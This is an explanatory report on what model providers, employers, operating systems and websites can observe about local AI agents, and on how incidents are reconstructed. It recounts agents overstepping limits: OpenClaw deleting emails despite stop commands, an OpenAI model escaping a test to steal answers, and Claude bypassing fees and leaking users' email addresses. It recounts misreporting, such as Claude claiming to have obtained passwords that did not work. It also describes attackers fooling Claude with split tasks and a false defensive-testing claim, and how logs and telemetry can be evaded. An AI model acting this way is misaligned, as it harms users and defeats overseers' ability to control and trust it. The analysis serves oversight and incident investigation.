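The last column gives the defaults in Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026. These defaults change if a company builds Claude Code into its own platform and marks the installation as managed by the host. Metrics are then on by default for Bedrock, Google and Foundry as well.

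Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's domain name, such as `example.com`, to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites. The check doesn't send the rest of the address or the contents of the page. It stays on by default on every route, so Anthropic can learn which sites an agent is about to visit even when Amazon runs the model. The general switch for non-essential traffic doesn't stop this check, which has a separate setting.

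Anthropic's desktop app has different defaults from Claude Code. When a customer connects the app to one of these cloud services, it sends conversations only to that service, but it still sends crash reports and usage analytics to Anthropic unless the customer turns them off. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* explains how to turn them off. An organisation that changes four settings and uses the offline installer can run the app without connecting to Anthropic. Anthropic warns that it then cannot see failures remotely, so the customer will have to collect logs by hand to get support.

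Codex can also use Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure, or a model on the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* mentions no change to Codex's default metrics in these cases, so users who want nothing to reach OpenAI should turn the metrics off themselves rather than assume that switching model providers does so.

### What the agent programs report about themselves

When the user connects directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, both companies' agent programs send some telemetry by default.

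| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and performance metrics | On; `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` turns them off | On, anonymous; `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` turns them off |
| Error reports | On, sent to the monitoring company Sentry; `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` turns them off | Counts of failures are part of the metrics |
| Feedback | Sent only when the user runs `/feedback`; kept for five years | Sent only when the user runs `/feedback` |
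| Transcript after a survey | Sent only if the user agrees; kept for up to six months | No equivalent listed |
| Detailed export to the customer's own server | Off | Off |

The metrics contain very little about what an agent did. Claude Code's metrics cover areas such as speed, reliability and patterns of use, but contain no code or file paths. Codex's metrics include a count of tool calls, with the type of tool and whether the call succeeded, but not the command itself. If Codex had run the photo script, OpenAI's metrics would have recorded the deletion of 340 receipts as one successful use of the shell tool, the same as the `cat` command that prints a README file.

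Transcripts contain much more, and users send them by choice. The `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Claude Code also occasionally asks how a session is going. It records only a rating from the answer, but may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, it uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw session log from the user's disk. It removes recognisable API keys and access tokens first, but sends file contents as they are.

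Someone who has just lost their receipts might well run `/feedback`, and this may be the most likely way for Anthropic to hear about such an accident. But the user has to notice the loss and connect it with the agent. Users will also tend to report dramatic failures more than quiet ones, so counting reports wouldn't give Anthropic a reliable accident rate.

The setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` lets a user turn off all of Claude Code's optional traffic except the check on website names. Model traffic continues. Privacy law governs whether a company may collect telemetry by default.

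### Traces for the customer's own server

Claude Code and Codex can produce much more detailed records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data about how programs run. These records go to a collector, a server the customer chooses, and are separate from the metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI receive. A user could run a collector at home, but the feature is mainly for organisations.

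Someone has to turn the export on, and even then, by default, Anthropic replaces the text of prompts and responses with a marker and omits the details of tool calls. For the photo session, the collector would receive an event showing that the shell tool ran successfully, how long it took, and that its result was a few bytes long. It would also receive the source of the permission, such as a configuration setting or the user's click. The permission source could be useful in a dispute because it helps distinguish a command that a person approved from one that ran because approvals were off.

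With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` on, the event also includes the command, here `python3 tidy.py`. The record of the earlier step, in which Claude wrote the script, would include the script's text, but Claude Code cuts each value in these events after 512 characters, so the line that deletes files could easily be missing. Customers can get more by turning on traces, a beta feature that links each prompt to the resulting model requests and tool calls. If they also turn on the setting for tool content, traces can include up to 60 kilobytes per item by default.

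Even these fuller records would not list the deleted receipts, because Claude Code cannot observe what happens inside the script. It does pass the script an identifier, which a program written to use it can attach to its own steps so that they appear in the same trace, but a quick script for tidying photos would hardly ever do that. To find the deletions, an investigator would need a record from the operating system or security software.

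Trace identifiers help with joining requests. When tracing is on and Claude Code is connected directly to Anthropic, each model request carries an identifier that links the customer's record of that request to Anthropic's. After an incident, the customer and Anthropic could use these identifiers to match their records request by request. By default, Claude Code doesn't send the identifier to other model providers or through a customer's own proxy.

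Codex's export is similar. It records conversations, approval decisions and tool results, including a snippet of each tool's output, and hides the text of prompts unless the customer asks for it. Running the program with network access turned off makes the agent safer, but according to OpenAI's *Codex*, it also prevents the export from reaching the collector.

Anthropic's desktop app lets a customer export the complete text of every request and response, but Anthropic doesn't receive this content through the export. A business customer may therefore have the most detailed record of an agent's work, while the model provider has a shorter-lived copy of the traffic and some anonymous counts. A private user will usually have no such export.

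### Why missing telemetry proves little

When Anthropic has no record of Claude Code activity on a particular computer on a given day, it cannot tell why. Perhaps nobody ran Claude Code, or the user may have turned telemetry off, blocked Anthropic's addresses in a firewall, or connected through Bedrock, where the metrics are off by default.

Organisations face a weaker version of the same problem with their own collectors. Anthropic lets administrators fix the address to which Claude Code sends its records, and the program then blocks a developer's attempts to redirect them. But unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects what to export, a developer can still turn off a whole category of records. A settings file in a project folder can do the same if no higher-priority setting prevents it. Code from a stranger may therefore be able to stop the export, though it can't turn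 the export on or choose where the records go.

Records can also be lost by accident. Codex sends events in batches and sends any that remain when it shuts down, so a crash or power cut could lose the last few, which are often the ones an investigator most wants. If the small program that supplies Claude Code's login for the collector fails, the collector receives nothing from the session until the program works again.

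Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out. The agent runs on a machine the user controls, and the source code for Codex and OpenClaw is public. A user with some skill can build a version that sends no events or sends invented ones. An agent running without a sandbox usually has the same file access as the user, so a command it runs could also change the telemetry settings, either by mistake or because of instructions hidden in a web page. Encrypting the data in transit doesn't prevent any of this, because encryption only protects the data from outsiders and these changes happen on the user's own machine.

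Model traffic is better evidence than telemetry in two respects. Users can't turn it off and still use a hosted model, and the provider's own servers produce the model's half of the conversation. If Anthropic still has the traffic from the photo session, it can establish that Claude wrote a script that deletes files. But the other half comes from the user's machine, where a modified program could change the user's instruction before sending it or report success for a command that never ran.

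A provider can therefore be fairly confident about what its model requested but much less confident about what happened next. If the user claims that Claude deleted 340 receipts, the stored traffic might make the claim plausible, and the lack of an error report would be almost no evidence against it. The better evidence is on the user's computer, in the agent program's logs and any traces the deleted files left on the disk.

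## What employers, operating systems and online services can see

An employer may run security software on the computer where a local agent works, the operating system keeps its own records, and any online service the agent contacts receives its requests. Some of these records cover things the model provider never learns about, but most were designed for purposes other than establishing what an agent did.

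### Agent discovery on work computers

Many organisations install endpoint security software, which records activity on their computers and blocks anything suspicious. Until recently, this software had no dedicated way to recognise agents. At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft explained that local agents run as ordinary processes, so security teams had little context for working out what an agent had done.

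Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, now identifies agents by observing their activity. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's general release for Windows and macOS in October, covering more than 50 agents and MCP servers. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reports that Defender could find more than 60 agents by mid-November. The supported agents include Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Ollama Desktop, an app for running downloaded models. An employer can therefore detect some of the software used in arrangement C, even though the model's developer can't.

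Defender records each agent's name, version and vendor, the process it runs as, and the device and user account. It also lists the MCP servers the agent is set up to use, sometimes with the command that starts them. Microsoft's documentation also mentions an "auto-approve status", which should help an employer find people who have turned off approvals.

This inventory contains very little about the agent's work. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type once, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as a single entry. If the photo session, in which Claude's script deleted 340 scanned receipts, had taken place on a work laptop, the inventory would show that the employee used Claude Code there, but nothing about the receipts.

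A separate feature, runtime protection, checks what the agent is doing. It relies mainly on hooks, which are points where the agent program lets other software inspect an action and stop it. Microsoft says Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response, and scans them for prompt injection. In audit mode, Defender lets the action continue and alerts the employer's security team. In block mode, it stops the action and alerts both the security team and the user. Digital Matters found the feature's status unclear in November, because Microsoft had announced it as generally available but still labelled it a preview in the documentation.

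Hooks give Defender roughly the same information that Anthropic gets from model traffic, so Defender has the same gap. In the photo session, it would have received the instruction, the script, the command and "done". None of that is prompt injection, so Defender would probably not have raised an alert. Unlike Anthropic, though, the employer's analysts can search the agent data together with other records from the same computer, and those records may show what the script did to the disk.

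The results go to the employer's security team through a portal that Microsoft runs, not to the model provider. Discovery requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, which comes with Microsoft's larger business packages. Business Premium includes a different version of Defender, and Digital Matters found no statement from Microsoft on whether discovery works with it. Employers also have to enrol each device, so OpenClaw running on an employee's private laptop won't appear in the inventory. The freelance accountant has no employer and most likely no such software.

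### Isolation also blocks monitoring

When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine, their security teams asked why their endpoint software couldn't see inside. The isolation that restricts the code's access to the computer also prevents the computer's security software from monitoring the code. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed, and says Cowork appears to endpoint software as "an opaque hypervisor process" (a hypervisor is the program that runs a virtual machine).

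Cowork's work is only partly hidden. According to a June 2026 help page, Anthropic keeps Cowork's file and web tools running when the virtual machine fails to start, which suggests that those tools run outside it. Shell commands and scripts run inside it, so if a script deleted files from the accountant's shared folder, endpoint software might register the deletion but couldn't inspect the command behind it.

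Anthropic's workaround is to let administrators export event logs to their own collector, which it concedes "is not the same as live monitoring". The exported events always include users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, even if the administrator has chosen not to capture content. In June, Cowork's activity was also missing from Anthropic's audit logs and Compliance API. Anthropic had added it to the API by July. Before then, a company that hadn't set up a collector had no central record of what Cowork did.

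Employers can still monitor an isolated environment if the supplier builds a way to report from inside it. Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which lets people run Linux within Windows, also uses virtualisation, and Microsoft offers a plug-in that gives Defender more visibility into it. A similar plug-in for Cowork would need maintenance and could weaken the barrier, but that still seems better than making employers choose between containing an agent and monitoring it.

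### What Windows 11 records

The operating system's maker may also learn that someone uses an agent. Li (2026), in *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools*, took apart a Windows component called `MissionControlAggregator.dll` and found a list of program names, including `claude.exe`, `codex.exe` and `cursor.exe`. Windows already generates events when programs run. The component compares the names in those events with its list and records a yes or no for each of four command-line agents and five desktop agents. It records other developer tools only by category, such as compilers.

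The original events also include how long a program ran and how much the user interacted with it, but the component appears to discard those details. Li found no prompts or source code in the component's report.

To test the component, Li renamed a copy of the Windows command prompt, `cmd.exe`, to `codex.exe` and ran it. The component identified it as Codex. Since a matching name is enough, the record can be wrong, and someone could presumably avoid being recorded by renaming a real agent. OpenClaw isn't among the nine entries.

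The evidence that this data reaches Microsoft is less complete. Li found the record in the queue of diagnostic data waiting for upload, but the anoni.net community's *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) points out that Li documented no outgoing connection. Windows had marked the record as optional diagnostic data, which users can turn off in Settings. Li didn't repeat the test with that setting off, so it is only an inference from the label that turning it off stops the record.

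Li ran the test on a single virtual machine, where the agent check was already active as part of an experiment Li had not turned on. In a virtual machine made from Microsoft's public installation image, the check was off by default. So Microsoft may be running it on only some computers, and nobody outside the company knows how many. A day after Li's post, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten* that Microsoft had not commented and that there was no independent confirmation. By 25 November, Microsoft still hadn't published what the records are for.

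Others can easily check that the name list exists, and an upload seems likely given where Li found the record. Even with an upload, Microsoft would learn only that a program with a certain name ran during a certain period. That information matters for privacy, and whether Microsoft needs consent to collect it is a question for privacy law, but it would hardly help anyone find out what happened to a folder of receipts.

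### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Operators of websites and other online services can see the exact request they received but often can't tell whether a person or an agent sent it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) offers the most detailed proposal for changing this. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines three ways of getting it.

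An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as an extra line in a request to a website. It might show only that an agent is involved, or it might identify a particular one. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, safety test results and the people responsible for it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running a financial scam, the regulator could use the identifier to find the card and ask the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down.

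Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with automated systems. It doesn't require storing the data, so it is easier for customers worried about confidentiality to accept. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out sensitive data. A monitoring system could also pause an unusually large action until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend suspicious payments.

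Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, kept for use after an incident. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services, as well as the company running the agent, keep logs, because a service has a better record of its own tool's effects. Some harm takes a long time to appear, so logs may have to be kept well after the agent stops running. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more and expose more about the user.

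The proposal mainly concerns agents that a company runs as a service or that are built on a model a company hosts. Chan and colleagues call this company the deployer, though the EU's AI Act uses the word differently. They argue that the deployer is well placed to apply all three measures because it already has access to the agent's inputs and outputs.

This is less true of local agents. When Claude Code downloads something from a website, Anthropic's server produces the tool call, but the user's computer sends the request to the website, so the agent program would have to attach the identifier. Someone using an open-source program such as OpenClaw could remove that code or copy another agent's label. The provider can still monitor and log model traffic, though with the gaps that the photo session illustrates.

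### Agents that bypass the model provider

Chan and colleagues recognise that people can avoid hosted models altogether by downloading one, and suggest two other places to apply their measures.

Companies that rent out computing power could look for customers running large numbers of agents and ask them to prove they have visibility measures in place. But a person who rents one small server for OpenClaw uses too few resources to stand out, and a model running on a home computer involves no cloud company.

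Online services could instead refuse agents that don't identify themselves. A bank, for example, might accept transactions only from agents with an identifier from a trusted company. This would affect any local agent that needs the service, wherever its model runs. However, an agent can bypass the service's official interface and use the ordinary website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better ways to detect disguised agents, or requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They acknowledge that agents might forge identity documents or use stolen ones.

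They also raise serious objections to their own proposals. If people hand much of their lives over to agents, information about the agents is practically information about the people. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so having them monitor their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Poor security at one of them could also expose sensitive data to attackers. If services accept only agents from certified companies, users will come under pressure to choose those companies even when their logging is invasive or their agents don't work well in the user's language.

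Chan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary standards and open-source tools that would let anyone add an identifier, rather than calling for immediate adoption. Their example is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Requirements could be limited to high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and cover business use before personal use. Courts could also take compliance into account when deciding a user's liability, so that services wouldn't have to turn unidentified agents away.

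The narrower version seems easier to defend. A bank already has to know its customers, so an identifier adds little to what it knows about them. If every news site and library catalogue demanded one, people would lose much privacy for little gain in safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has a related concern about access. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defends the use of automated tools to find and preserve public information, and criticises work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards.

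### How agents identify themselves in practice

Staufer and colleagues also examined how agents identify themselves when they compiled their index of 30 prominent agents. The practices they found at the end of 2025 were far from what Chan and colleagues had proposed.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default disclosure that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Published, stable program name and internet address ranges | 7 |
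| Browser-like program name, with home or local internet addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

The User-Agent string is a line of text that names the program making a request to a website. Six agents used strings that resemble Chrome's. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself.

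Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A program on a home computer will normally use a home internet address, so such an address isn't necessarily a disguise, and published address ranges don't help a website recognise local agents.

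ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Websites can check the digital signature on each request against a public key from OpenAI. This works well partly because ChatGPT Agent runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, so OpenAI can keep the private key to itself. A local agent would need either a key on the user's machine, where the user or malware might copy it, or a way to have a server sign each request.

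Signing requests has become somewhat more common in 2026 through a protocol called Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an automated program signs requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key on a web domain. The signature establishes which service sent a request, but not that the service is trustworthy. Around 12 October, Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent without announcing it, and the bot detection company DataDome noticed. Few requests carried the signature, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

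A signature for a whole service doesn't distinguish between its users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how a website's server deals with an intermediary and can't see the person behind it. One remedy is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account, so that a site can act against one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. The code would also let a site recognise the same person's agent on later visits, which is the kind of tracking that Chan and colleagues warn about. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but hasn't named its members.

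No single body is in charge of this work. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) names eight organisations working on AI standards, though their work overlaps less than one might expect. For local agents, the closest thing to an identifier is probably Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which was in preview for GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code in November. Entra manages workplace accounts, so the ID will mostly help employers and will be of little use to a shop or bank that receives a request from someone's private agent.

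### An open-weight model at home

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model on their own Windows computer. They type instructions directly into the program, asking it to tidy the photo folder and then order a new backup disk from an online shop.

| Observer | Tidying the photos | Ordering the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Employer | Nothing, because it doesn't manage the computer | Nothing |
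| Microsoft, through Windows 11 | No entry for OpenClaw in the agent list Li found | The same |
| Cloud company | Nothing, unless the user rents a server | The same |
| Online shop | Nothing | The order, the customer's account and the home internet address |

Sending the instructions through WhatsApp would add that service to the list. The site that supplied the model may also have a record of the download, but that record wouldn't show how anyone later used the model.

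The shop is the only party in the table that could ask for an identifier, and it would have to trust a label the user can edit. If the agent buys the wrong disk, someone can at least look up the order. The photo task doesn't involve any service, so none of the measures Chan and colleagues propose would record the loss of the receipts unless the user kept a log on the computer.

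## How incidents on users' machines are found and reconstructed

In autumn 2026, several Claude Code users searched the session transcripts on their own disks and found that Claude had been sending their email addresses to websites. Anthropic and the websites had received the same information, but neither seems to have recognised the problem before users did.

### Email addresses in web requests

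*Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic added the account's email address to the text the model receives because users had complained that Claude invented names when it filled in the author field of a code file. Some websites ask automated programs to include a contact address in their User-Agent string. When Claude wrote its own download command for such a site, it sometimes included the account's address, leaking it to the site. Claude Code's built-in web tools have a fixed User-Agent string and weren't affected.

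*Claude Code* (Lazzaroni, 2026) traces the public warnings back to April, when a developer pointed out that Claude Code was passing the address to the model and asked for a way to turn this off. The project closed the request and labelled it inactive. In August, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model not to send the address to outside services unless the user asked. On 18 September, a developer reported that Claude had sent it anyway, to a service for Rust programmers.

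On 24 October, another user reported nine requests that three subagents had sent to the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) three to four weeks earlier, on 26 September and 3 October. On 29 October, a developer reported 15 such requests in four projects, some from as early as August. In one case, Claude sent the address six times in a single operation without telling the user. These counts come from individual users' transcripts, so they don't indicate how many people the leak affected.

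Another report, on 5 November, attracted much more attention. Its writer was receiving dozens of scam emails a day and blamed Claude Code. Lazzaroni points out that nobody has established this connection. Doing so would be hard because spammers can get an address in many ways.

Claessens (2026), in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, reports that Anthropic apologised and that it had received warnings for months. Anthropic's first fix, released on 2 November, makes Claude Code ask the user before a command sends out the user's email address. Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team acknowledged that this check misses some cases, such as when Claude writes a script and then runs it. Anthropic planned to stop giving the model the address at all, which is more reliable.

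The download commands were tool calls, so the commands and the address in them passed through Anthropic's servers when users were connected directly to it. Yet according to Cornelißen, the team said it had learned of the problem only a few days before the November report, when complaints spread on Reddit. Anthropic could have detected many of these requests by automatically checking outgoing commands for the account's own address, so more data from users' machines would have added little.

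### Deletions that users noticed

Users can notice a deletion quickly if they are watching. In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting many of the AI researcher Summer Yue's emails. Willison reproduces the chat, in which the agent announces each command as it runs it, including one to delete everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that a minute later, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued after each message.

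The chat survived, so the instructions and the agent's commands are well documented. But a complete list of the lost emails would have to come from the email service, which might still have the messages in its trash folder.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, published the output of a session in which Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost files it had been asked to move to a new folder. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it tried to move then overwrote the one before. Gupta discovered the loss during the same session, when the agent couldn't find the files either. The terminal output survived, but it didn't record each file being overwritten, so the explanation is partly inferred.

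Both users watched the agent work and could read its commands. The accountant whose agent works overnight would have neither advantage, and might not notice for months that a client's file was missing. Published cases probably over-represent sudden, obvious losses that people can document.

### Misuse and intrusions

Providers are better placed to detect people who use agents to attack others. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run through Claude Code and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating its extent. It banned the accounts involved and notified affected organisations.

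The attackers had divided their work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and had told Claude that it was helping with defensive security testing. Anthropic could connect the tasks because the traffic from all of them reached its servers, whereas each target could observe only the activity on its own systems. But Anthropic couldn't treat every success Claude reported in that traffic as real, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

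Sometimes the victim notices an incident first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an agent had broken into some of its systems, but it didn't know which model was behind the agent. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* explains that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and was trying to steal the answers to its test. This agent belonged to OpenAI and wasn't running on a customer's computer, but a company attacked by someone's local agent would have the same trouble identifying the model.

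Outside records can also reveal old activity. In September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues used data from a public web-scanning service to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*).

An investigation is easier when one company runs both the agent and the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a fee or access-token requirement for data. Anthropic ran these agents itself, and it notified the government agencies whose sites were involved. After a similar event on a customer's machine, it might have only the requests sent to the model and its responses.

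### Who can recognise each kind of harm

| Harm | Model provider | User | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses an agent to attack others | May find a pattern across many sessions | Is the attacker, so won't report it | May detect the intrusion but not identify the model |
| An agent sends personal data to a website | Receives the command, often with the data in it | Can find it by searching the transcript | Receives the data but may think the user agreed |
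| An agent deletes emails | Receives the commands | Notices quickly if watching | The email service can list what was deleted |
| A script deletes local files | Receives the script but no list of deletions | Notices when a file is missing | Receives nothing |

The SEC had no reason to be suspicious of a contact address in a User-Agent string, because automated programs often supply one there. To recognise the mistake, Anthropic would have needed to know that the user hadn't asked Claude to provide the address. The user was most likely to recognise the mistake, but didn't know the request had happened. An agent program could inform the user by listing, at the end of each session, any personal data it has sent out.

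If an agent ran on a downloaded model, the model's provider would not see what it did. An attacker's targets would then have to detect the attack themselves, and accidents would come to light only if the user or an online service noticed them.

### Reconstructing the loss of the receipts

Suppose the user in the photo session discovers three weeks later that the 340 receipts are missing. Several records might help.

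| Record | What it can establish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's local transcript | The instruction, the script, the command and the result "done" | 30 days after the last activity, by default |
| Shell history | Commands a person typed, but usually not the agent's | Until newer commands replace them |
| Windows file-system journal | Which files disappeared and when, but not which program deleted them | Until newer entries overwrite it, sometimes within days |
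| Backup | Which files existed on a particular date | Depends on the user's backup settings |
| Anthropic's copy of the traffic | What Claude wrote and requested | Often 30 days, depending on the account |
| A website's log | The requests the site received | Each operator decides, and some keep only two weeks |

The user should start by copying the transcripts to another disk, because Claude Code deletes expired transcripts when it starts up. Someone who opened it after five weeks to ask where their receipts were could destroy the best evidence. Users can extend the 30-day retention period in the settings, but few will think to do so before they have lost something.

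The transcript would contain the full text of `tidy.py` and the time Claude Code ran it. The user could then check the journal for a burst of deletions in the folder of scanned receipts at that time. Timing alone wouldn't prove that the script deleted the files, because a backup program or another person might have been working in the same folder. Linking each deletion to a program would normally require auditing or endpoint security software that was already running.

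A replay would be more convincing. The user could restore the photos, the receipts and the shortcut from a backup into a test folder, change the script to print file names instead of deleting files, and run it. If it printed the names of the same 340 receipts, the script would almost certainly be the cause. The test works because the script follows fixed rules. Giving Claude the original instruction again would be less informative because it might write a different script.

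The user could have edited the local transcript, so an insurer might want Anthropic's copy to confirm that Claude wrote the script. Shells normally save only what people type, so the shell history would not normally show commands that Claude ran. If `python3 tidy.py` did appear there, it would suggest that someone had also run the script by hand.

The email leak is easier to investigate in some respects, because the commands Claude wrote contain a copy of each request. Cornelißen recommends searching the transcript folder for files that contain both the user's email address and the words "User-Agent". A match needs checking, since the two might appear in unrelated parts of the file. Finding no match doesn't rule out a leak, because a command could have read the address from another file without including it in its own text.

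### What a website's log can add

If the user's transcript is gone, a website's log might still contain the request. In *A Scanner Named ARWP*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) used such a log to investigate an unfamiliar program that had visited a personal website. The log contained 56 requests, made in eight passes over the same seven pages. An automated daily summary had counted only 14, so an investigator should work from the original log.

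The program's declared name led to its public source code, and its eight internet addresses matched ones GitHub publishes for its rented computers. hrbrmstr could therefore tell which program had probably made the requests and where it had run, but not who had started it. Only GitHub or that person could reveal this.

The declared name can also be false. Known Agents' *What is Claude-Code?* warns that any program can call itself Claude Code and that Anthropic publishes no way to check. A matching name in a log is only a clue, so an investigator would also want the time and the home internet address to match the user's transcript.

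Some websites collect more than this. In *How Agents Show Up*, Loosemore (2026) tested several agents over three days in October 2026 on a website that tells people when their bins are collected. Meta's Muse agent couldn't be recognised by its internet address or when it first arrived, only once the page's own script was running and the agent began to click and type. When it had a choice, Muse used the service's programming interface instead of the website, and identified itself there when asked. The test covered a single small service, but it suggests that to detect disguised agents, a site has to record visitors' behaviour as well as their requests, which would also mean recording how every human visitor clicks and types.

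### Logs that expose tampering

A hash chain makes it harder to alter a log without detection. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

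h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins the two pieces of text. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0.

Suppose a log of the photo session has three entries. The user later wants to blame the agent program for the loss, so they change the second entry from "approvals off" to "approvals on". The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

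| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Code saves `tidy.py` | 4b7e | 4b7e |
| 2 | Approvals off; Claude Code runs `tidy.py` | 91c0 | d25a |
| 3 | Result: "done" | e83f | 07b6 |

If the user changes only the text of the second entry, anyone can detect it, because the first fingerprint combined with the new entry gives d25a, but the log still contains 91c0. But the user has the whole log and can recalculate the second and third fingerprints. The altered log will then pass every internal check.

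The change can be detected only if someone else already has one of the later fingerprints. If the user's employer received e83f on the day of the session, the employer can see that it doesn't match 07b6. The mismatch proves that someone altered the log but doesn't show which entry. A copy of the first fingerprint, 4b7e, wouldn't help, because it doesn't depend on the second entry.

These copies take little storage. A full SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so sending one every hour takes 768 bytes a day. The recipient can't read the log from a fingerprint, but could guess the text of a short entry and test the guess. The agent program can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry. Entries added since the last fingerprint can still be changed or removed undetected before the next one is sent.

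A hash chain also can't reveal events that were never logged. All three original entries are accurate, and every fingerprint matches, but the receipts don't appear in any of them. A modified agent program could also write a false entry, and the chain would preserve it. Hash chains are useful for proving that nobody rewrote a log after an incident, but they don't make the log complete or accurate.

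### Keeping logs locally or uploading them

A user can keep a detailed log and disclose the relevant part after an incident, or the agent program can upload the log continuously to the provider or an employer.

Uploading an agent's log protects the evidence if the laptop breaks or the agent deletes the local copy. It also lets someone look for patterns across many users and intervene while an agent is still running. But it collects large amounts of private material from people who will never have an incident, and someone has to deal with the resulting alerts. The email leak suggests that a company can receive the evidence and still overlook it.

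A local log keeps private material on the user's computer until there is a reason to share it. The user can then hand over one session and keep the rest private. The main weakness is that the user decides what to disclose, at least until a court orders more. Someone whose own instruction caused the damage may falsely claim that the log is gone.

A hash chain can reduce this problem if the agent program regularly sends fingerprints to an independent party. The user can't then quietly remove an embarrassing entry from the middle of the log. With a small change to the formula, the program can also let users withhold private text without breaking the chain. It first calculates a fingerprint of each entry and then uses that in place of the entry:

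h_i = H(h_(i-1) || H(e_i))

The user can give an investigator the fingerprint of a private entry without its text. The investigator can still check the whole chain and see exactly which entries' text the user has withheld.

Which arrangement is better depends on the kind of incident. Local logs would have been useless against the espionage group, since attackers wouldn't have shared them. They were enough for users to discover the email leak, and they would be the best place to start investigating the lost receipts. In the receipts case, continuous upload would only have given someone else a copy of the same log, which recorded the task as "done".

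For private users, a local log with fingerprints stored elsewhere seems the better default. Ideally, the log would be kept for much longer than 30 days, because tax records and client files can go unopened for a year and text takes up little disk space. But transcripts can contain passwords and confidential documents, which makes a longer archive more valuable to a thief, so the program should encrypt it. An employer has a stronger case for uploading logs to its own server, because it is responsible for the work and has staff who can investigate.

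### The state of research

Research on AI incidents offers more guidance on what to record than evidence about which methods work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions, monitoring practices and reporting schemes, and identifies the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap. It also finds that no single party can observe every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among providers, cloud companies, other developers and users.

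Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though operators control the infrastructure those services run on. The share could well be higher for local agents, because the provider can't observe the user's disk, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many incidents go unreported.

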